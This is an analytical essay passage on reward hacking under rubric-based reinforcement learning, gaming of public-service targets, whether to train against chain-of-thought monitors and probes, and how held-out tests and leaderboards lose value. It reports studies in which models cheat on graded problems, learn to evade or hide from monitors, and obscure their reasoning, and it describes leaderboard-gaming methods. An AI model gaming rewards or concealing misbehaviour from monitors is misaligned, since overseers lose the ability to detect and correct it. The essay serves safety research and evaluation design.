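Block dropout groups such criteria and removes them together, so the whole requirement disappears with probability of about f. Software forms the groups before training by comparing the criteria's wording.

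Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether two criteria reward the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues checked this on saved answers to eight science prompts. When criteria were dropped independently, verdicts on a removed criterion correlated at 0.41 on average with verdicts on its closest match among the remaining criteria. Dropping criteria in groups based on the verdicts themselves would have reduced this to 0.07. The groups used in training were based on wording, so they probably removed less of the duplication.

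### Results

The next table shows the average gold score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600, after overoptimisation had begun.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% removed | 50% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
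| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the gold score by up to 7 points in science and up to 3 in medicine. The smallest model gained nothing when half the medical criteria were dropped. The largest model improved most on criteria that demand some substance. When half the science criteria were dropped, its answers met 55.9% of comparison criteria, up from 41.9%, while the share they met of criteria that ask for an example rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

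Almost every figure in the table comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% removed, which the researchers trained twice. One run averaged 26.2%, which gives the 3-point gain, and the other averaged 23.1%, about the same as with no dropout. Two runs with the same settings can differ by as much as the largest medical gain, so the medical results are weak evidence that dropout works. The science results are more convincing, because all six dropout runs beat their baselines, two of them by more than 6 points.

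Block dropout has the same problem. It beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six tabulated comparisons. But the 2.8-point lead comes from the second of two pairs of runs for the medical model. In the first pair, independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

Dropout also left most of the decline in place. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% removed and 16.4 with 50% removed. When training continued for two full passes through the data, the models with dropout stayed ahead, so dropout did more than postpone the same collapse. But peak scores were about the same with and without it. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a model scoring 67.5%, about 10 points above the later average with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to people who can't use a gold judge to decide when to stop.

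### Does an uncertain reward discourage gaming?

It seems obvious that a trick is less worthwhile if it works only half the time. But dropout makes genuine improvements count only half the time too. Let δ_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Before the division by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over its group, up to a constant, is Σ w_k δ_k. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, the lead has

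mean (1 − f) Σ w_k δ_k and variance f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k².

The mean reward shrinks by the same factor for every answer, so on average the reward favours the same answers as before, and only the noise differs. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but they call this a motivating intuition and don't claim to have established it.

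The explanation works least well for generic tricks. The method draws a separate selection of criteria for each prompt. Each training step covers many prompts, about 64 in science, judging by the dataset size and training length. If "well-organised" appeared in all 64 rubrics, it would count in about 32 of them at every step. The noise would largely average out, and the bulleted summary would earn its reward as reliably as before.

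The noise from dropout may help in some less specific way. The science model's answers stayed more varied with dropout, which would give it more chances to find good ones. Training with the same amount of noise, but unrelated to the criteria, would be a useful test of this. Dropout may also merely slow overoptimisation, though gold scores were higher with dropout even when the training judge over-credited the models to the same degree. For example, when 40% of criteria were over-credited, the medical model scored 31.3% with half the criteria dropped and 28.5% without dropout.

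### Reweighting criteria and adding new ones

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, using a method called POW3R to give more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. It averaged 27.0% on the medical test, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R concentrates pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game. That is plausible, but they used a simplified version of POW3R, and the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the gap between their two identical runs. Removing 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

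Another approach, used by a method called RIFL, is to add criteria that penalise known failures. Somebody has to write those criteria, though, and Yang and colleagues didn't compare RIFL with dropout. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite a judge's rubric from examples whose real outcomes were known. On a test of customer-service agents, the judge then passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. The whole difference came from three attempts, and the judge's overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They also didn't train a model against the new rubric, so they didn't test whether it holds up under optimisation.

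*RubricArmor* (2026) also argues for repairing rubrics before training, as a complement to dropout. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that a program can check, and shows the judge only the material it needs for each criterion. Repairs like these can remove a flaw, whereas dropout only makes it count less often. But a flaw has to be found before it can be repaired, and dropout doesn't require finding it.

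### Targets in the English health service

Public services faced the same problem long before anyone trained a language model on rubrics. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the annual star ratings that the government introduced for English health service organisations in 2001. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one published score, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* explains that an ambulance service that fell well short on one key target received six penalty points, enough for a rating of zero stars.

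Reported performance improved. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Some of this improvement was probably genuine. In surveys of emergency department patients, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation meets its targets, central government can't tell from the figures whether it is performing well overall. The organisation may have neglected whatever the targets left out, met the targets in a way that defeated their purpose, or falsified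 the data.

They found examples of all three problems:

- Emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government measured their waiting times.
- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their records to show response times under the eight-minute target.
- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

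Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the rules for assessment in advance and the details afterwards, but not letting managers know everything at the time. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where a camera is, but not whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it. They also want random inspections and independent audits of the data.

Uncertain timing would have helped most with the emergency departments. If a department knows which week will be measured, it needs extra staff only for that week. If any of the 52 weeks might be measured, it has to keep the extra staff all year or risk being measured without them. The government still measures only one week, but gets much of the benefit of measuring all of them. Rubric Dropout can't save effort in this way, because its judge marks every criterion.

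Unannounced measurement would not have stopped the ambulance trusts, because they could alter their records every week. Catching them required an audit. Choosing randomly among the existing targets would not have protected the eye patients either, because none of those targets covered follow-up appointments. An inspection might have protected them, since staff often tell inspectors about problems that no statistic records. Bevan and Hood didn't test their proposals, and they expect them to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

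### Secret, random and after-the-fact measures

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several ways to make a measure harder to game, and the drawbacks of each. The designer can use many different measures, keep some secret, weight them randomly, or choose among them after people have acted. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a measure, how people would game it.

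A secret measure can still motivate people if they understand the goal behind it. Pupils can study for an exam without seeing the questions, but not without knowing the subject. Using several measures doesn't help if the same trick, such as cheating in exams, works on all of them.

An evaluator who chooses the measures afterwards can discard any that people have gamed, and people who expect this have less reason to game them. But the evaluator can also use this freedom to favour friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests publishing a fixed list of possible measures and allowing the evaluator only to drop some or change their weights. A random draw, under rules set beforehand, leaves the evaluator even less discretion. But the weights will then usually differ from those the designer thought best, so the incentives match the goal less closely.

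### When superficial answers satisfy every criterion

Changing or concealing the criteria doesn't help if an answer can satisfy all of them without being good. If s_k is 1 for every criterion, the reward is 1 whichever criteria drop out. This is close to what happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Late in training, the largest medical model received 98.0% of the available reward on the full training rubrics when trained without dropout, and 97.6% when trained with half the criteria removed. The training judge accepted almost everything in both cases. Varying the criteria doesn't correct an error that the judge makes on all of them.

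A better judge doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used strong models as judges to compare a rubric-trained model with the original. The trained model won when the judges followed the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original when they assessed the answers without one. Training had improved the qualities in the rubric at the expense of others, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity, which dropout can't protect because no criterion mentions them.

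### How long secrecy lasts, and whether it is fair

Secret criteria also become known over time. Manheim notes that people infer what is being measured from who gets rewarded, and that officials whose own performance depends on the results may be tempted to tell them. He recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as exam boards do. Rubric Dropout keeps drawing from the same list of criteria, so it is more like an exam board that reuses old questions in new combinations. A criterion with a 50% chance of removal in each draw is almost certain to count at least once in ten draws, and a criterion shared by many prompts counts far more often.

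Judging people on randomly chosen criteria can be unfair. Suppose an inspector checks 5 of 10 standards at random and passes anyone who meets at least 3 of them. Someone who meets 6 of the 10 standards fails 26% of the time, and someone who meets only 4 passes 26% of the time. A model goes through thousands of draws during training, so most of the luck averages out, but a teacher or a surgeon may face only one. Using the same selection for everyone, as Rubric Dropout does within a group of answers, makes the comparison more consistent, but it still favours whoever happens to meet the standards drawn.

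Some people object to treating evaluation as a contest between evaluators and those they evaluate. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, found that New Zealand hospitals had gamed a six-hour limit. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, later argued that strict targets reflect distrust of professionals and may have made it worse. They would rather have patients, local providers and central agencies agree on the measures. Secret measures seem likely to damage trust further, and they also deprive honest staff of quick feedback about what to improve. But an agreed measure is easy to game because everyone knows it, so agreement works best where most people share the goal. A training process doesn't have to keep a model's trust in this way, so concealment is easier to justify there than in a hospital.

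## Why a criterion left out of training is worth more as a test

Rubric Dropout removes each criterion only some of the time, so the model still trains on all of them. A developer can instead leave a criterion out of training completely and use it only to decide whether to accept the finished model, but then the criterion does nothing to improve the model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much less useful a test becomes when the developer trains models to pass it.

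### Rejecting models or training them to pass

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells an example Matt MacDermott gave in 2025. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. One idea in ten works. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer picks ideas at random, 100 training runs give these results on average.

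| | Models | Pass the test | Fail the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned. Suppose the developer saves the test until training is over, throws away any model that fails, and starts again with another idea. This is rejection sampling, and the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of runs pass, the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average (1/0.18).

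Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change can make a misaligned model pass the test without making it aligned. Training will probably produce that change. All 100 models then pass, but 90 of them are misaligned, so a passing model has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott compares this to two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate the same sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and anyone who can translate it on the spot probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so people look up the translation before they reach him.

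Rejection sampling and best-of-K selection both leave the candidates unchanged, yet rejection sampling works well and best-of-K went wrong in the three-answer example. The difference is that rejection sampling accepts the first candidate that reaches a fixed standard, and a longer search doesn't raise that standard. On a test that gives scores, this amounts to quantilisation, because it picks at random from the candidates above the pass mark.

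Quantilisation's limit on harm therefore applies here, with the pass rate in place of q. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous model that is certain to pass. With a pass rate of 18%, the developer ends up with such a model at most 5.6 times in 1,000. Training against the test has no such limit, because it can make a rare kind of model the usual result.

### Using several tests, or a weak one

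A second test can help a lot if it makes different mistakes than the first. The next table assumes that every test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Tests are independent if passing one doesn't make a misaligned model more likely to pass another, and the same is true for aligned models.

| Tests held back | Chance that an accepted model is aligned | Average number of runs |
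| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two independent | 90% | 11.1 |
| Three independent | 98.8% | 13.6 |
| Two that always agree | 50% | 5.6 |

Most real pairs of tests would fall in between. If half the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, instead of a tenth, a model that passes both has a 64% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott concedes that rejection sampling achieves little when aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining several weak tests could make up for this in principle. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, passing seven independent tests would raise the chance from 1% to 56%, but the developer would need about 118 training runs on average to find a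 model that passed them all. Seven independent tests may also be hard to find, since Kohli's panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

### When training on the test gives a better result

The figure of 10% for training against the test assumes that this training makes no more models aligned than before. A reply to MacDermott drops this assumption. Whatever the training method, Bayes' rule gives

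odds after passing = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the number of aligned models for each misaligned one. The likelihood ratio is the share of aligned models that pass, divided by the share of misaligned models that do. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1/9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after passing are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a 50% chance that the model is aligned.

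Training on a test usually lowers its likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test. According to the reply, only the product of the two matters. The next table compares MacDermott's two cases with two others.

| What the developer does | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after passing | Average number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the test back | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
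| Trains on it, with no gain in alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Trains on it, with some gain | 30% | 3 | 56% | 2.1 |
| Trains on it, with a large gain | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |

In the last case every model passes the test, so it is useless, but the developer still does better by training on it than by holding it back. If training on the test makes it useless, doing so is worthwhile only if it multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by more than nine, which means raising the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

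This argument is correct but hard to act on. Every model passes the test in both the second and fourth rows, so the developer sees the same results whether 10% or 60% of the models are aligned, and needs another criterion to tell the two cases apart.

Training on a test may raise the share of aligned models. A test that a finished model could easily game may still influence a weaker model early in training, just as some checks work on children but not on adults. If a model's values become hard to change later, early training on the test could do lasting good even if the test is useless by the end. It's also unclear how much we can infer from the fact that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the rest of the training strongly discourages that change, a small penalty for failing the test won't bring it about.

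A developer may also know how to guarantee some desirable property by design. Every model will then pass a test for that property, so the test provides no information, but it would be silly to leave the property out just to keep the test useful.

Training can also make a test worse than useless. Suppose a model scores well on a test by admitting few mistakes. A mostly aligned model might honestly admit the few it makes, while a misaligned one learns to admit none. If 10% of models are aligned, and 80% of those pass along with all the misaligned ones, then a model that passes has only about an 8% chance of being aligned. A developer would then do better to keep the first model than to keep trying others until one passes.

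Training on the test is also cheaper, because rejection sampling discards whole training runs, and the largest runs are very expensive. With MacDermott's numbers, the chance that at least one run passes is 45% with three runs and 63% with five. If a developer runs out of money and releases a model that failed, the chance that the model is aligned is only 1.2%. A developer who can afford only one run, and will release the model whatever the test shows, gains nothing from holding the test back.

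### When training ideas fail together

MacDermott's calculation treats each run as independent, with a one-in-ten chance of success. Commenters objected that real training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because the same community develops them and tries them on similar models. Many ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The first run still has a 10% chance of being aligned, or 50% if it passes. But each failure is evidence that no idea works. If the first run fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If two runs fail before one passes, the chance is 1.2%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will always get one, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time, so rejection sampling is no better than using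 the first run without testing it.

A milder assumption is that either 20% of ideas work or none do, with equal probability. Before testing, a model again has a 10% chance of being aligned. Continuing until a model passes raises that chance to 35%, which is less than MacDermott's 50% but much better than with no test.

So the number of failures matters, and a developer should report it along with the final pass. After repeated failures, it is sensible to look for a different kind of idea or to stop. The reply to MacDermott recommends using a good test on early runs to identify bad ideas and drop them. The developer then learns more from each failure than by drawing another idea at random. But this uses the test to steer the search, and each such use makes the test somewhat less valuable.

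### Should developers train on what they use to inspect a model?

This question matters most for monitors, which are judges or other detectors that look for misbehaviour. A monitor can read a model's final output or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It can also be a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Developers routinely train models on judgments of their output, and the dispute is mainly about whether to train on judgments of the chain of thought and internal activity too.

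Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the warning into a rule. Developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. Otherwise, they lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, John Wentworth also objects to training on outputs, because this too rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

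Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, disagrees with a general ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. Researchers currently accept this for outputs, discourage it for the chain of thought and mostly ignore internal activity. Nanda sees no reason in principle to draw the line there, and thinks experiments should decide. Some things may also be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

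He adds that training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. If a model can do well only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be extremely robust, but if good behaviour would earn nearly as much, the monitor only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. This qualifies the assumption in MacDermott's example that defeating the test is always easier.

Bronson Schoen replied that developers need a detector that played no part in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still, in theory, check the internal activity. A developer who trains on internal activity and then finds nothing wrong has nothing deeper left to check. Schoen also worries about the burden of proof. He expects companies to assume that a useful technique doesn't teach models to hide things unless someone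 has shown that it does.

Nanda answered that "held out detector" is too broad a term, because there are many ways to read a model's internal activity, and training that defeats one may leave others working. A probe for one concept may also keep working when a probe for another fails. He agreed that researchers should find out how often models learn to hide things, and thought this would be fairly easy to test.

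They also disagree about how much there is to lose. Nanda doubts that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, yet provides a good test, and says there are no lie detectors he trusts. By the odds formula, a test with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is hardly worth protecting. But this argument doesn't apply to the chain of thought, which Nanda accepts is easy to read and clearly useful. It also bases the loss from training on a test's value today, which could grow as researchers improve the test.

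OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how training on a monitor can produce concealment. Such training has also sometimes produced honest behaviour, depending on how strong the monitor was and how tightly the developer constrained the training. So Yudkowsky's warning describes a real danger, but Mowshowitz's "never" is stronger than the evidence supports. A developer can't use that monitor alone to tell honest behaviour from successful concealment, because it stops flagging problems in both cases.

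*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes, accepts the warnings for the usual set-up but describes an exception. Byrnes thinks that the human brain rewards some thoughts for their content, but uses that reward to change only what a person wants, while beliefs change according to whether predictions come true. The reward therefore doesn't push beliefs towards whatever would score well. To copy this in a neural network, developers would have to separate the parts responsible for beliefs from those responsible for desires, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

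### Why the held-out criterion has to make different mistakes

A criterion left out of training is a good test only if it catches bad models that got past the training criteria. These aren't typical bad models, so a test that catches 90% of ordinary misaligned models may catch far fewer of them. A test with the same blind spots as the training criteria catches none of them, even if the developer never trained on it.

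The obvious experiment is to train a model against one monitor and measure how much worse other monitors become. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this as part of a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems whose grading had a known loophole, so they could tell exactly when the model cheated. A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, acted as the monitor, and Qwen3-4B lost reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer.

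The researchers then gave answers from three of these training runs to three other judges, which had played no part in them.

| Judge | Role | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | Trained against | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The held-out judges lost nearly as much accuracy as the one used in training. They came from three other developers, so choosing a judge from a different company was not enough to prevent it from sharing the training judge's errors. The intervals are wide, and the true losses might be much smaller. All four judges also used the same prompt, which could have given them some of the same weaknesses. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the losses.

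Suppose the held-out test in MacDermott's example lost accuracy in a similar way and caught 60% of misaligned models instead of 90%. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A model that passed would have a 20% chance of being aligned, but a developer who relied on the test's original accuracy would think the chance was 50%.

Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors with purely random errors by reversing some of the correct verdicts. Artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate prevented cheating at least as well as realistic ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% monitor, a cheating answer earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model could not improve its one-in-ten chance of escaping notice by cheating differently.

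A developer can't choose a monitor by its accuracy on ordinary examples. The four judges in the study were about equally accurate before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. The researchers recommend checking judges' robustness and how far their errors coincide, as well as their accuracy. They could check these things because they knew about the loophole. Without such an outside standard, a developer can't detect errors that all the judges share.

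A held-out criterion can lose value even if it differs in kind from those used in training. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found that training with a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can still make its written reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may do the same with its reasoning. This weakens Schoen's hope that a developer can always look one step further back, but doesn't refute it, since they also found ways to reduce the effect.

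### Discarding answers during training

Some developers drop any answer that a monitor flags during training, so the model learns only from the rest. This resembles rejection sampling but has a different effect because the model keeps changing. In MacDermott's procedure, a rejected model has no influence on the next one, and the developer never adjusts the accepted model to the test.

Suppose a monitor misses some cheating answers, and these make up 1 in 11 of the answers that pass. If cheating earns enough extra reward to double its odds in each round of training, the odds rise from 1:10 before training to 16:10 after four rounds. Most passing answers are then cheats, though the monitor and its threshold haven't changed.

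Wong and colleagues tested this kind of filtering. When the monitor was a probe, penalties had encouraged the model to disguise its internal activity, and filtering prevented this. In some runs the model still learned to cheat, using answers that the probe couldn't recognise from the start. When the monitor was a language model, filtering didn't help. Filtering out answers may therefore damage a probe less than penalising them, but it doesn't make the probe a held-out criterion.

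### Dividing criteria between training and testing

A developer with several criteria has to decide which to train on and which to hold out as tests. Suppose two independent tests each pass 90% of aligned models. The strong test passes 10% of misaligned models and the weak one passes 30%, so their likelihood ratios are 9 and 3. Assume that training on either test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, that training on both raises it to 50%, and that a test becomes useless for evaluation once the developer has trained on it.

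| Train on | Hold back | Aligned after passing | Average number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Both | 75% | 9.3 |
| Strong test | Weak test | 56% | 2.1 |
| Weak test | Strong test | 79% | 2.9 |
| Both | Neither | 50% | 1 |

Training on the weak test and holding back the strong one gives the best result, and takes about a third as many runs as holding back both. This assumes that the tests are independent. If training on the weak test also damaged the strong one, so that the strong test caught only 60% of misaligned models, a model that passed would have a 49% chance of being aligned. The developer would then do much better by training on neither. Nobody knows these numbers very accurately, and the gain of 4 percentage points over holding back both tests is small compared with the loss if the assumption is wrong.

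The strong test may also be the more useful one to train on, since a weak monitor is easier for a model to defeat. A developer who has only one strong criterion can't get its full value for both training and testing. This is a good reason to develop more criteria, particularly ones that rely on different evidence.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some proxies for good behaviour, and perhaps on many. It recommends choosing monitors so that the easiest ways to evade one are easy for another to catch, and keeping several other monitors out of training. It also recommends teaching a model the principle it has broken rather than just penalising each offence a monitor finds, because a penalty rewards concealment as much as improvement. That seems sensible, though a developer would still need a held-out criterion to know whether the model had learned the principle.

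Some kinds of training also do less to weaken a monitor than others. The post cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that training on the chain of thought made it less informative when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the answer. Penalising any mention of cheating creates such a conflict if cheating earns full marks, whereas rewarding clear writing needn't conflict with solving the problem.

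Nanda makes a similar distinction between training against one fixed probe and retraining the probe throughout training. In the first case, the developer may be able to train a new probe afterwards and use it as a test. In the second, the model has to get past each new version, and may end up with internal activity that no probe of that kind can read. A commenter replied that getting past one probe won't necessarily make a model unreadable to the next. Nanda answered that repeating the process puts much more pressure on the model's readability itself. Retraining the probe would probably make the training more effective, so a developer may be tempted to give up the test for a better result now.

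*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on an interpretability technique once, but would have to run their evaluations on the version from before that training and keep that version available to the public. This avoids repeated rounds of training that leave only the misbehaviour the technique can't detect. Evaluations of the earlier version are a fair test of the model before that training, but they can't show whether the training removed a problem or hid it, so the later version still needs its own test.

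Whether a developer could ever do without a held-out criterion is more controversial. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* calls it plausible that, with enough different monitors, a developer could train on all of them and be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. Commenters objected strongly. One argued that a held-out measure is what would show which of the two had happened, and that developers should give it up only in an emergency. Another wanted developers to reserve at least one test, never training on it or anything like it, and thought the chain of thought was the best candidate.

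The author replied that developers can also judge a training method by thinking through what it is likely to reward, and that parents don't avoid teaching children how to behave just to keep some situations as a test. The first point is true, but as the author admits, people's intuitions about what training will produce are often wrong. The comparison with parents is less convincing, because parents see how their children behave in many situations that nobody prepared them for.

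## How a held-out criterion loses its value

A developer can keep a test out of training and still end up with a model that overfits it, by using the test scores to decide which changes to keep. Suppose the developer scores a model on the test, changes the training data, scores the new model, and keeps the change only if the score went up. After fifty rounds, some of the improvement will be real, and some will come from changes that happened to suit those particular test items.

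In adaptive data analysis, the questions an analyst asks of the data depend on the answers to earlier ones. The usual margins of error assume that the analyst chose what to measure before seeing any results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that analysts routinely break this assumption, for example by tuning a model's settings on the test set or checking test results to decide when to stop training.

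### Raising a score with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an extreme case from machine learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle. The host publishes the test questions, keeps the answers secret, and shows each team's best score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates the public score from only some of the questions and uses the rest for the final ranking. In Blum and Hardt's simulation there are 12,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 4,000 count towards the public score. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

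1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of those lists give.

A random list gets 50% of the public questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. The lists the entrant keeps average 50.63%. Each of them is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any public question, and a majority vote combines hundreds of these small advantages. A normal approximation gives the following public scores.

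| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

On the other 8,000 questions, the vote is right only half the time. The entrant doesn't need to know which questions count towards the public score.

The second column shows the optimiser's curse, which grows very slowly. The vote produces a much larger false gain because it uses the scores to build a new submission. With k submissions and n questions, that gain grows roughly as the square root of k/n.

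Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this. The entrant uses only whether each list scored above or below half, and Blum and Hardt prove that the method still works if the published scores are wrong by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. A language model developer does much the same thing by trying a hundred small changes that make no real difference, keeping the ones that raised the score, and combining them.

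### How many answers a test can give

If someone fixes k models in advance and scores each on n items, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 items, this chance stays below 5% for a five-point error even if k is 12 million. The entrant with the random lists needs only about 200 submissions to gain five points.

Dwork and colleagues explain the difference by counting how many bits of information the analyst has received from the test. After b bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2^b different sets of answers, so the next model submitted is one of at most 2^b possibilities. The chance of a misleading score is therefore at most 2^b times what it would be for a model fixed in advance.

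Each pass-or-fail answer from a held-out test reveals at most one bit, so it at most doubles the bound on the chance that the test score is wrong by a given amount. With 4,000 items, the chance of a five-point error is at most about 4 in a billion before any answers. The bound is still only 0.4% after 20 answers, but it passes 5% after 24. A small test can become unreliable after far fewer answers. With 100 items, the bound for a 15-point error is 2.2% before any answers and 8.9% after two. These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test will usually do less damage.

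The test can give many more answers if few of them are failures, because the analyst could then have seen fewer patterns of answers. A hundred answers with at most three failures can occur in 166,751 ways, compared with 2^100 if any number can be failures. With at most three failures, a test of 4,000 items still has less than a 0.1% chance of a five-point error. Dwork and colleagues use this in a method called SparseValidate, which stops answering after a set number of failures. The method suits an analyst whose work is usually sound, but it suits MacDermott's developer badly, since 82% of that developer's training runs fail and each failure the developer learns from uses up some of the test.

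### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. It shows a team's new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however often it submits.

As a result, the entrant with the random lists can combine only about 7 useful lists in the vote instead of 500, because on average only about 7 of 1,000 random lists score higher than every list before them. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce, while the error of Kaggle's method grew quickly.

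With k submissions and n held-out items, the Ladder's worst-case error is about the cube root of log(kn)/n, so the number of submissions hardly affects it. But because of the cube root, reducing the error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 0.01 requires a million items, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It also raises the question of why an organiser with a million spare items wouldn't let the entrants train on them.

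The same paper describes a way to get around the Ladder. A new account has no previous best, so the Ladder always shows its first score, and an entrant with unlimited accounts can use a fresh one for every submission. Blum and Hardt had suggested a stricter version that avoids this problem by keeping a record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found another weakness in the Ladder, which hides small changes in the score but still shows larger jumps. An attacker can learn from each jump by trying out features one at a time and noting which of them caused it. In a simulation with shuffled labels, where no feature could really predict anything, all ten features chosen this way matched the public labels by chance, and a model built on them strongly overfitted the public score.

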